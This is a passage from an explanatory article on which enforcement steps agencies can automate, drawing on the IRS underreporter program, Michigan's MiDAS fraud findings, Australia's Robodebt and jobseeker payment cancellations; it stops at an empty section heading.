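# Which enforcement decisions an AI agent can make alone and which need a person

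## How enforcement cases are processed and where judgement enters

Tax offices, benefit agencies and lenders have to find people who owe money or have broken a rule, notify them, and collect. An enforcement workflow is the series of steps from spotting a possible breach or debt to notice, decision, penalty, collection and appeal. Computers have taken over parts of this work since the 1960s. Software now flags people, sends notices, stops payments and calculates debts, often before an official has looked at the case. The newest such software is the AI agent, which is built on a language model and carries out several steps of a task by itself, such as reading letters, looking up records and drafting a decision. How much of the workflow an agency can automate depends on what each step decides, and the steps differ widely even in a small case.

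### One case, from match to appeal

A hypothetical American warehouse worker declares wages of $40,000 on a tax return, but the employer reported $46,000. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, handles such cases through its Automated Underreporter program. The program's clerks follow a manual, *IMF Automated Underreporter (AUR) Control* (2025), which sets the order of the steps.

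Processing starts with data matching, the comparison of two sets of records to find people whose entries disagree. If an employer reports paying a worker $46,000 and the worker's tax return shows $40,000, a computer calculates the $6,000 discrepancy and flags the return. This discrepancy is not yet a debt. The employer may have typed 46 instead of 40, or the worker may have filled in the return from a first wage statement and never received a corrected one, which included a $6,000 bonus, because it went to an old address.

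Staff cannot work every flag, so the agency selects some. That selection is a choice between outcomes. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts the Australian government's bills, published *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), which lists whether to start an investigation among the typical decisions that call for judgement. In a mass program, nobody makes that judgement about each worker individually. The IRS selects cases in bulk, considering overall coverage.

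A tax examiner then reviews the selected return and makes a provisional finding of fact about whether the mismatch needs explaining or something else on the return accounts for it. According to TRAC's *IRS Computerized Document Matching Program*, a table from a data research centre at Syracuse University, the computer found 11.6 million returns with potential discrepancies in 1996. Staff reviewed 3.2 million of them and closed 956,000, nearly a third, without contacting the taxpayer. They wrote to the other 2.3 million taxpayers, and about a quarter of those cases ended with no adjustment. An edition of the IRS manual from the 2000s let certain categories of mismatch skip the examiner's screening, and the system generated the notices.

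If the discrepancy remains, the worker receives a notice. The IRS's *Topic no. 652, Notice of underreported income* describes it as a proposal, not a bill, and gives the recipient 30 days to agree or disagree. Whoever reads the reply has to decide whether it disputes that income was underreported or admits it and offers an excuse. "My employer made a typing error" is a dispute, and if true it ends the case. "The corrected statement went to my old address" is an excuse, which can affect the penalty but not the tax owed. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, the IRS's in-house office for taxpayers in difficulty, explains that the agency may then accept the return as filed, ask for more information or send a formal notice of deficiency.

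A worker who does not reply also receives a notice of deficiency, which starts a period set by law for petitioning the United States Tax Court. If the worker neither petitions nor settles the matter, the case defaults and the IRS assesses the tax, which turns the proposal into a legal debt. For many types of closure, the system creates the assessment record automatically. At a tax rate of 12 percent, the worker owes $720 plus interest.

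The amount owed is calculated, but the calculation depends on a finding of fact that may not have been made by anyone if the taxpayer didn't reply. Under the manual, a case also defaults when the Post Office has returned the notice and the IRS has no better address. The worker who moved house could end up with a debt without having read the notice, even if the employer's typing error was the only cause.

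Next comes any penalty, and with it the judgement of an excuse. The IRS penalty handbook allows relief for "reasonable cause", which staff must judge case by case. They consider what happened and when, how it prevented compliance, how the person handled their other affairs in the meantime, and what they did once the obstacle had gone. Serious illness may qualify; forgetfulness generally does not. The handbook's list of acceptable explanations is expressly incomplete, so no programmer could turn it into a full set of conditions. The same handbook contains a second kind of relief, First Time Abate, which works in the opposite way. It removes penalties for late filing, payment or deposit from taxpayers who meet fixed conditions, chiefly three preceding years without a penalty. IRS software can check much of this, though staff must verify records the program does not reach. (The worker could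 not use it, since it does not cover penalties for understated income.)

At collection, the agency must again choose whether to demand the whole sum, accept instalments, or allow more time where immediate payment would cause a substantial financial loss. The worker can appeal by going to the Tax Court before the assessment or by asking the IRS to reconsider the closed case afterwards. A person may then have to examine everything again, from the employer's figure to the excuse.

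### The terms for decisions and errors

A decision is rule-bound when its outcome follows from established facts and a fixed rule. The $720 is rule-bound once somebody has established that the worker earned the extra $6,000. A decision is discretionary when the law lets the official choose between outcomes based on the person's circumstances, as with the payment plan. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide from the office that handles complaints about Australian federal agencies, lists the usual signs of discretion in a statute: the word "may", a range of options, or a broad standard such as the public interest.

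Excuses don't fit neatly into either category. An official who accepts the lost wage statement as reasonable cause may have no further choice to make, but no fixed rule determines whether to accept it. OPC groups evaluative questions like this, such as whether someone made reasonable efforts, with true discretions. That grouping makes sense for automation, because in both there is no limit to the circumstances that might matter. Some legal systems restrict or forbid automating such decisions.

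An adverse action is a step that takes something from a person, such as a penalty, a debt, a seizure or a stopped payment. In the worker's case, the first adverse action is the assessment, since the earlier letters contain only proposals. An interim measure is an adverse action that the agency takes while it is still examining the case. The standard example is suspending a benefit payment during an inquiry, where the person loses the money before the agency makes a finding, rather than after it as in the worker's case.

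A wrongful action, or false positive, is an adverse action against someone who did not owe the debt or commit the breach. A missed case, or false negative, is a real debt or breach that the system does not pursue. The 1996 figures include an unknown number of missed cases because nobody reviewed 8.3 million of the flagged returns. If the IRS had sent a bill for every flagged return, it would have caught more real debts but also charged many people who owed nothing.

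Agencies try to limit both errors through escalation, which means passing a case from the automated system to a person with the power to decide it. A help-desk worker who can only read out what is on the screen does not count. The escalation threshold is the score, sum of money or period of time at which a case is passed on, and an agency can derive it from how serious each error is relative to the other. Where a system scores cases, an agency may also set a review band, the range between automatic closure and automatic action in which a person decides. For example, it might automatically close every case that scores below 20 out of 100, automatically act on those above 90, and give the rest to staff. Escalation depends on staff actually making the decision, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can reduce their review to a formality.

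### Why agencies automate

The most obvious reason to automate matching is that no workforce could compare so many records by hand. The IRS processed 271.4 million returns and other forms in fiscal year 2025, according to its *SOI Tax Stats*. The year before, it received almost 4.6 billion information returns, the reports from employers, banks and other payers that are compared with tax returns.

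Cost supports the same conclusion. *Compliance presence*, a chapter of the IRS's yearly data book, reports that the agency closed 987,460 underreporter cases in fiscal 2025 for $5.9 billion in additional assessments, and 497,621 audits for $26.8 billion in recommended tax. That is roughly $6,000 a case and $54,000 an audit. Six thousand dollars does not pay for much of an official's time, and the IRS has fewer officials than it did. Its workforce has fallen by 25 percent, according to the *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) from TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the agency. The underreporter program also closed fewer cases in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2022, when it closed 1,582,131, according to *Tax Enforcement*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

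The IRS, meanwhile, had 126 active AI uses in its inventory in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The actual rise was less steep, because 43 of the uses had begun before August 2022 but were added to the inventory late, and 77 of the 126 were still in development.

Speed also helps the people facing enforcement. Interest on the worker's $720 runs from the date the return was due, so a mismatch found after two months costs the worker less than one found after two years. A program also applies the same rule to everybody, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman counts better consistency among the benefits of a well-designed system.

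*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) gives an example of how badly officials can use discretion. The officials who once awarded student grants in the Netherlands had very wide leeway. Some decided that a girl needed less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for their own education. A computer processing the application would not have seen the car. Any case for human judgement in enforcement has to account for decisions like these.

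OPC warns in its guidance, however, that automation can produce a large volume of inaccurate decisions in a short period. A mistaken rule causes the same error in every case it applies to until somebody notices, whereas a careless official errs one file at a time and the next official may not share the habit. Consistency helps only if the rule is right, so for decisions that could do serious harm, the Commonwealth Ombudsman advises a plan for repairing errors and more scrutiny than for decisions whose effects are brief and easy to reverse.

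### From deciding cases to designing the system

Bovens and Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, used the student grants and a second case, speeding fines, to explain what happens to officials' discretion when agencies computerise. They distinguish three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet citizens and decide their cases, using computers at most to store data. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials work within templates set by the computer. By the early 1980s the grant officers could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposals, and after a new law in 1986 their successors only typed in forms. In a system-level bureaucracy, officials handle an individual case only if a citizen objects.

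Dutch speeding fines went through much of this change at once. Before 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge decided the cases that remained. Afterwards, a camera recorded the number plate and a central office sent out a fixed fine with no human intervention. An official looked at the case only if the driver appealed. The new law no longer allowed a prosecutor to reduce the fine for a driver who showed that a traffic sign had been missing.

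On Bovens and Zouridis's account, discretion in both cases moved to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turn the statute into decision trees. These people decide what a vague term means for everyone at once. When the student grant system was built, its designers translated the travel-expenses rules in a way that an administrative court later refused to accept. A wrong reading by one grant officer would have affected only that officer's files. Bovens and Zouridis conclude that parliaments should supervise such design work much as they supervise legislation, and that citizens need hardship clauses through which they can raise circumstances the program has no field for.

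Bovens and Zouridis limit their account to large agencies that process routine cases under detailed law. They expect automation to come easily only where a statute has an if/then structure. Where the law merely lists interests for an official to weigh, there is little to program. They also cite Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions improved when expert systems supported officials fully, but that most errors arose where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis infer that the screen-level arrangement, in which a person is nominally in charge of the machine's proposal, may be the worst of the three. Adding a person to an automated step therefore does not guarantee a better decision.

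### Fixed rules, scoring models and AI agents

Bovens and Zouridis had in mind software that applies fixed rules. Its designers write out the conditions, the same input always gives the same result, and an outsider with access to the rules can check them line by line. Such software suits calculations, but it can't take account of a fact it has no field for. When the worker's letter about an old address arrives, the system can record little more than the arrival of a reply.

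A scoring model finds features that were associated with fraud or unpaid tax in past cases, then scores each new case by how closely it matches them. The score can help an agency choose which returns to examine. It cannot establish that this worker received the $6,000, because even an accurate score describes a group of similar people, some of whom owe nothing. An agency that treats a high score as a finding of liability has skipped a step of the workflow.

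An AI agent can read the letter. It could recognise that the worker disputes the employer's figure, look up the wage records, and draft a decision with reasons. This removes some of the rigidity that worried Bovens and Zouridis, since the facts no longer have to fit a form. It also brings back a risk from the old grant office, because software that reads the whole file can give weight to details that should not count, as the head of department did with the car. The designers' choices lie partly in written instructions and partly in the language model's training, and a court or a parliament will find them harder to inspect there than in a decision tree. Agents are recent, however, and most of the evidence on wrongful enforcement comes from fixed rules and scoring models.

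## Michigan and Robodebt: fraud findings and debts issued without a person

From October 2013, Michigan ran software that could record a finding of benefit fraud, add a penalty and start collecting the money before any official had looked at the case. Australia began automating welfare debt recovery in a similar way in 2016. Both systems applied fixed rules, and both governments later gave up the automated findings and paid compensation. Lawsuits and inquiries later documented both workflows in detail, including the hour when the Michigan program closed a file.

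### From mismatch to fraud finding in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency pays weekly benefits to people who have lost their jobs. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) searched the claims for discrepancies. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the steps in *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* (2020), issued in a lawsuit by five claimants.

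When the wages an employer had reported were inconsistent with the benefits a claimant had drawn, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who corresponded online had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. If a claimant missed the deadline, the program found both that the agency had overpaid them and that they had knowingly and intentionally misrepresented or concealed information.

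Ticking certain boxes on the multiple-choice form also produced a finding of intentional fraud, even if the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional. MiDAS had no programming that could establish intent. It applied the agency's written rules, called logic trees, which derived intent from a ticked box or a failure to respond. The system therefore treated a question that calls for judgement as though fixed rules could answer it. An earlier version of the form had warned claimants that failing to respond would lead to a fraud finding, but the new version omitted this warning.

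The program usually made its findings at night and then issued three documents. The first explained why the claimant had not been entitled to the money. The second, which had the same title and form number, said the claimant had misled the agency. The third demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. They could appeal later for good cause, but the notices did not tell them so. After the 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand with interest. If the claimant still did not pay, it had the federal and state tax authorities turn over the person's tax refund, and then it garnished their wages.

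Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants, drew benefits in the spring of 2014. MiDAS posted a questionnaire about unreported wages to her online account in February 2015. She did not answer, and she testified that she had never received it. The agency's notice then recorded that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June. It reclaimed $362 for each of those 13 weeks, $4,706 altogether, and added a penalty of $18,824. Few people who work while claiming benefits earn the same amount to the cent for 13 weeks, and the court saw evidence that the figure came from "income spreading", in which the agency divided a lump of reported pay evenly over a period. (Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency during her bankruptcy. Her case illustrates how the agency arrived at the sum, and does not establish what she really earned.)

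The questionnaire and three fraud findings went to Kristen Mendyk's old address after she had moved, and no one questioned her at her new one. According to the log, the program moved her cases from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The state took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. Mendyk conceded in the lawsuit that she had misreported her wages but said it was a mistake. If it was, she owed the overpayment but not the penalty, which the agency had set at more than twice the overpayment.

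This sort of failure was more likely with old claims, because someone who has found a job has little reason to keep checking the unemployment agency's website. According to an earlier opinion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the claimants alleged that MiDAS reviewed claims from the six preceding years, so it sent questionnaires to people whose benefits had ended and who no longer used their online accounts.

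A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had proposed the income spreading for cases in which neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures. It also advised the agency to reverse a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the consequences seemed too harsh. CSG's proposal was more cautious than the system the agency built in one respect, because the program would only recommend decisions and an examiner would review them. But examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the program, an arrangement that rewards automation bias.

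### What Michigan's reviews counted

The best-known figure about MiDAS is that it was wrong 93 percent of the time. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported this figure in December 2016, after the state had reviewed some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged as fraud. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, the state had reviewed 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them.

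That was an interim result. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then turned to cases in which staff had played some part. It published a first count of these cases in May, in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), and the final totals in August, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

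| Published | Cases | Reviewed | Share of fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Decided by computer | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017 | Some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017 (final) | Decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017 (final) | Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The comparable figures are 85 percent and 44 percent, which are both final totals. The 93 percent that people often compare with the 44 percent covers only the first batch, from December. If the final group of 40,195 includes that whole batch, the agency reversed about 74 percent of the computer's remaining findings, a lower rate than in the first batch.

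A reversal meant that the agency withdrew the finding of fraud, but the person could still owe money. According to the agency, in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. Their debts may have been real, but the penalties were wrong. The penalty, which could be up to four times the overpayment, was usually the larger part of the bill.

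Other people had no proven debt at all. Of the reversals the agency had counted by May 2017, all in cases with staff involvement, 72 percent stemmed from averaging wages over a whole quarter. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed such averages as proof that someone worked in a particular week, so reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't. Some people who did commit fraud will have benefited from that rule, but nobody can tell how many.

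The gap between 85 and 44 percent only loosely measures the value of human involvement. Cases were not randomly assigned to the computer or to an investigator, and those that reached an investigator may have had better evidence from the start. The figures also leave out 4,955 cases that had already gone through an appeal. The agency was reviewing its own decisions, so a different reviewer might have confirmed fewer of them.

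Staff involvement could also add little judgement to a decision. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, employees who decided cases applied the same logic trees as the program. An official who must find fraud whenever a form is missing adds no judgement. In the case of Hyon Pak, another of the five claimants, an employee typed in answers Pak had written by hand two years earlier and opened the fraud issues. About four hours later, the program closed them with findings of fraud. In Michelle Davison's case, employees' names appear beside nearly every step, but the agency still sent the questionnaire to an address where she said she no longer lived and did not resend it after she updated her address. She won her appeal in 2017.

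The comparison is therefore weak evidence that people improved the findings. It is much stronger evidence that human involvement in Michigan was inadequate, since the agency could not uphold 44 percent of the findings that had gone to an investigator. Neither figure measures missed cases, because the reviewers looked only at people the system had already accused.

### How Michigan's automated findings ended

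The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2021) recounts testimony from Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, that he had recommended against the fraud-finding trees and that his advice was not followed. The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, switched off automated fraud findings around August 2015 after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The following month an administrator at the US Department of Labor wrote to her that an automated system may not make fraud determinations, and that each one requires a complete investigation and a chance to rebut the allegation. Moffett-Massey replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. In November the Department of Labor formally found a violation. Michigan later passed a law against fraud determinations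 based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

Revenue may help explain why the warnings carried so little weight, since a wrongful fraud finding brought in money until someone successfully contested it. Michigan Public reported that a state fund receiving penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature had just drawn $10 million from it to balance the budget.

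In early 2017, Michigan settled a federal suit by agreeing to suspend collection under the automated system and to review the system's fraud findings. It was already reviewing about 50,000 cases by then, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017). That August, the state said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

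The suit by Cole, Mendyk and the others was less successful. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that two agency supervisors were immune from the remaining claims because no earlier case had clearly established that the agency's procedure was unlawful (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, FindLaw). None of the four claimants left in the case had lost current benefits. The agency had sought repayment of past benefits, and had sent them questionnaires and notices with a right of appeal months or years before it took anything. The judges did not decide whether the forms themselves violated due process, the right to adequate notice and a fair hearing before the state takes someone's property.

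Claimants did better in the state's own courts. Grant Bauserman had drawn unemployment benefits until March 2014, and that December the agency told him he owed $19,910. He protested on time through the agency's website, but the state's hearing office sent the protest back. In June 2015, while the matter was still open, the agency took his tax refund. Three months later it concluded that he had been entitled to every payment and returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people in his position could claim damages from the state for a violation of due process. Two of the three dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a remedy. The third would have kept an older test that weighed several factors and denied damages under it.

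A judge gave final approval to the state's $20 million settlement on January 29, 2024, the Michigan Department of Attorney General announced in *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). More than 3,000 people share the money, according to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, a notice from the claimants' law firm, Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers. The agency's review had covered nearly 50,000 people. Part of the difference comes from a 2019 ruling in the same case, which started the six-month period for bringing a claim on the day the agency first took a person's property. The State of Michigan acknowledges in *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) that the ruling reduced the number of people who could be paid.

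### Income averaging in Australia

Robodebt was a debt-recovery scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019. Much like MiDAS, it started with a discrepancy, in this case between tax records and what benefit recipients had declared. The main automated phase, called the Online Compliance Intervention, launched fully in September 2016. A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported on the scheme in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog post, reproduces much of the report's overview.

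Under Australia's Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit depends on what they earned in each fortnight. The tax office's records came from employers, who could report one total for a period as long as the whole financial year. To compare these records with fortnightly earnings, the department divided the yearly figure evenly among the fortnights.

A casual worker might earn A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights without drawing a benefit, then lose the work and receive benefits for the other 13, truthfully declaring no income. The tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. The program divides this by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 with no earnings, so it treats the worker as having concealed A$13,000.

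The size of the false debt depends on the benefit. Suppose it pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would cut the payment by A$450. The worker owes nothing, but over 13 fortnights they appear to owe A$5,850, nearly everything they received. The scheme could also add a 10 percent penalty, which would be another A$585.

A second worker might earn A$2,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, declare none of it, and earn nothing for the rest of the year. This worker would be entitled to no benefit and would owe the full A$6,500. The tax record would still show A$26,000 and the declarations zero, so averaging would again produce a debt of A$5,850. Because the program had the same inputs for the honest worker and the dishonest one, no change to the formula could have distinguished them. Averaging gives the right answer for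 people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many benefit recipients' earnings vary.

### The checks that Robodebt removed

For years before Robodebt, the Australian department had matched tax records against benefit records and picked out about 20,000 files a year in which the discrepancy was large and an overpayment likely. A compliance officer then reviewed the file, contacted the recipient to check for a simple explanation and, if there was none, required the employer to say what it had paid and when. The department could raise a debt only after these steps. Officers used averaging in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that it reflected their real income.

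Robodebt was meant to examine 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, roughly fourteen times as many as officers would have reviewed for the same period. The Royal Commission thought that earlier reviews had probably already recovered most of the money, because officers had chosen the files most likely to show a debt. The program therefore moved into cases where a debt was less likely, and it dropped the checks that would have shown whether there was one. At its peak it sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files staff had once reviewed in a year.

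Robodebt shifted both the work of checking income and the burden of proof to recipients. The department sent them a letter with an income total from the tax office and told them to explain it online. If they did not reply, or the system did not accept their details, the system averaged the total and raised a debt. Recipients might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had gone out of business. The department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters, and staff had instructions to send callers back to the website, because the expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

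Even recipients who cooperated could end up with a debt. Some logged in, saw the correct employer and total for the year, and confirmed them. The system did not warn them that it would then spread the total over the whole period, including months when they had not worked.

The department had reason to expect that many people would not respond, because only about 40 percent of those it approached in its 2015 pilots made contact. Some former recipients had moved, and others no longer checked the online account that held the letter. By late January 2017 the system had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those whose cases it had processed.

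The problem with Robodebt began before the software. In a manual pilot in 2015, staff also relied on the tax data to raise a debt when nobody replied. They had the same instruction as the later software, and, as in Michigan, their involvement did not supply the missing evidence.

### How far it went and how it ended

Figures for Robodebt vary with what they count. The Australian Greens, a political party, say on their page *Robodebt* that A$1.7 billion in debts was asserted against 453,000 people. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that 526,000 people received notices. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

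In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised the department that averaging might not be consistent with the Act. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated after a wave of press reports about wrong debts, but this outside check failed because officials withheld or misdescribed information the Ombudsman needed. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the system complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared the Cabinet submission, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct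 and cleared the other four people whom the Royal Commission had referred.

The scheme lasted until September 2019, when the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser, advised that aspects of the averaging broke the law. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely by averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The government then cancelled the averaged debts and refunded what it had collected.

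The Royal Commission's report, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, concluded that the automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did." Another passage, which appears in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023), says that in the online phase nobody meaningfully intervened in calculating debts or notifying people of them, so debts based on wrong or wrongly applied data went out without review. "A key factor" is a fair description because, although averaging was unlawful whoever did the arithmetic, officers who had to contact employers could never have done it to hundreds of thousands of people.

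The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It said that affected people should have a clear path to a review, and that agencies should explain in plain language how the process works and let independent experts examine their rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body with the power to audit such systems.

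Compensation came in two rounds. The Federal Court approved the first class-action settlement in June 2021. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes how the government paid A$112 million in interest and legal costs and accepted that some of its decisions were invalid. Reports often value that settlement much higher; iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* puts it at A$1.8 billion.

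The first settlement did not take account of what the Royal Commission later uncovered, and the claimants' lawyers appealed against it in September 2024. The government agreed to pay another A$475 million, and the Federal Court approved the payment on June 23, 2026, according to *New robodebt class action settlement* by Services Australia, which now administers benefits. SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered for a share, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. Those who chose a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Payments to people who asked for an individual assessment are due to start in mid-2028, almost twelve years after the online system opened.

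### An inference treated as a fact

Michigan and Australia each correctly found that two records disagreed, then added assumptions that nobody checked. The first was that pay reported for a quarter or a year had arrived in equal portions. This assumption alone could produce a debt even when both records were accurate, and it accounted for 72 percent of the reversals in Michigan's interim count of cases with staff involvement.

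The next assumption was that people who did not reply had no explanation to give. A missing reply is evidence of a debt only if people who owe money fail to reply more often than people who don't. In the Australian pilots, about six in ten people made no contact. If that share was the same among those who owed money and those who didn't, a missing reply left the probability of a debt unchanged. Michigan went further and treated an unanswered form as proof of what the claimant had intended.

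By the time a penalty or seizure followed, the record no longer showed the assumptions behind the debt. It listed an overpayment and, in Michigan, a finding of fraud, so a collections officer who opened the file saw a settled debt. Debra Singleton, who ran Michigan's collections unit for overpaid benefits, testified that her unit had no role in deciding whether a claim was fraudulent or how much a claimant owed.

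Both governments issued debts without first asking employers which weeks the person had worked, though they had the power to ask. Australian officers used to make this check, and Michigan's reviewers did it afterwards. A program could send the request as well as a person could, and an AI agent could read the payroll records that came back. Without those records, an agent, like the old software, would have only a yearly total and no way to determine which fortnights it belonged to.

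## Australia's jobseeker penalties: a discretion the software left out

Australia's penalties for unemployed people went wrong differently from Robodebt, because an official examined every case. Between April 2022 and July 2024, the government cancelled the benefits of 964 people after officials found they had no reasonable excuse for missing an appointment or another obligation. Nobody decided whether cancellation was the right response, although by then the law required that decision too.

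### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

The penalties are part of the Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF), which started in July 2018. People on unemployment benefits have to agree to a job plan, apply for a set number of jobs and attend appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) makes the policy, and Services Australia pays, reduces or cancels the benefit. Most people also have an employment services provider, an outside organisation that DEWR pays to help them find work. The provider sets their tasks and reports any they miss. About 641,000 people had these obligations in each month of late 2024, according to the *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), a review by the consulting firm Deloitte for DEWR.

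The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) sets out the steps that lead to a penalty. Everyone starts in the Green Zone. If a person misses an obligation and the provider sees no valid reason, the provider records a demerit and the person moves to the Warning Zone. After three demerits, the provider holds a capability interview to check whether the tasks suit the person and whether something in their life is stopping them from meeting the requirements. After five demerits in six months, Services Australia does a similar check, called a capability assessment. Failing to attend a job interview brings the next check forward. A person found unable to meet the requirements goes back to the Green Zone, while a person whom Services Australia considers capable enters the Penalty Zone.

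The first failure in the Penalty Zone costs one week's payment and the second costs two. After the third, the payment stops, and the person waits four weeks and has to apply again. Four weeks of payments are worth A$1,430 at the 2025 basic rate for someone with a partner, which is A$715.10 a fortnight. A person who goes three months without a failure returns to the Green Zone.

| Point in the process | Question | Who decided, April 2022 to July 2024 |
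|---|---|---|
| Missed obligation | Was there a valid reason? | Provider |
| Three demerits | Can the person meet the requirements? | Provider |
| Five demerits | Can the person meet the requirements? | Services Australia official |
| Failure in the Penalty Zone | Was there a reasonable excuse? | Services Australia official |
| Third such failure, no excuse | Is cancellation the right response? | Nobody |

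### "Must" becomes "may"

Nobody had needed to answer the last question before 2022. The Social Security (Administration) Act had said that an official "must" reduce or cancel the payment of a person who had persistently failed to meet their obligations and had no reasonable excuse. An amendment that took effect on April 8, 2022 replaced "must" with "may", so an official who rejected the person's excuse could then choose whether to impose the penalty.

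Judging an excuse means deciding why the person missed the appointment and whether that reason is good enough. Choosing a penalty is a separate decision about what the agency should do now, and it can depend on facts unrelated to the excuse. According to the government's explanatory memorandum for the amendment, officials could withhold a penalty that "will have no practical effect or is otherwise not the appropriate response". The Act did not list what they should consider.

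The Commonwealth Ombudsman gives the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day. Suppose she overslept. She has no excuse, but an official could still reasonably decide that taking four weeks' income from someone who attended that day would achieve nothing. Under the new wording, unlike the old, that judgment could have saved her payment.

The software had no step for deciding whether a failure should lead to a penalty. If an official accepted the jobseeker's excuse, they recorded this and the payment continued. If they rejected it, they recorded a failure and the system immediately cancelled the payment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that officials did not consider whether to impose the penalty on their own initiative either. Deloitte found no evidence that the system had ever contained a function for discretionary decisions, or that anyone had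 switched one off.

The Act lets DEWR's Secretary, the department's top official, arrange for programs to make decisions, and it treats the results as the Secretary's own, so using a computer was not unlawful in itself. The Ombudsman objected that nobody had exercised the discretion Parliament created. In its guide on automated decisions, the Ombudsman's office notes that the courts have not settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally. It advises agencies to obtain independent legal advice before automating a discretion, and to make sure their systems do not constrain officials who have one. The guide thus leaves open whether an AI agent could lawfully weigh up a penalty, but it does not support the TCF's arrangement, in which neither the program nor the official did so.

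An AI agent could repeat the mistake. It might collect the evidence and draft a finding on the excuse for an official to approve. If that approval triggered the penalty, the log would show human review of every case, even though no one had reviewed the choice of penalty.

### Who lost their payments

DEWR counted 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), 46 percent of those affected were First Nations people, who made up about 16 percent of those using the employment providers. For 24 percent, the records showed at least one sign of vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or trouble with reading and writing. An official choosing a penalty could have considered these circumstances, but Deloitte found that the software did not use such indicators when it assessed cases.

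There were too few cancellations to justify leaving people out of the process on grounds of volume, the usual reason for doing so. The 985 cancellations occurred over almost 27 months, or about 37 a month across the country. An official had already opened each file and investigated the failure, so asking one more question would have added little work.

The amendment also covered the one-week and two-week penalties, known as reductions. DEWR paused these in March 2025, but the Ombudsman's finding of unlawfulness applies only to the cancellations.

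### Why nobody changed the software

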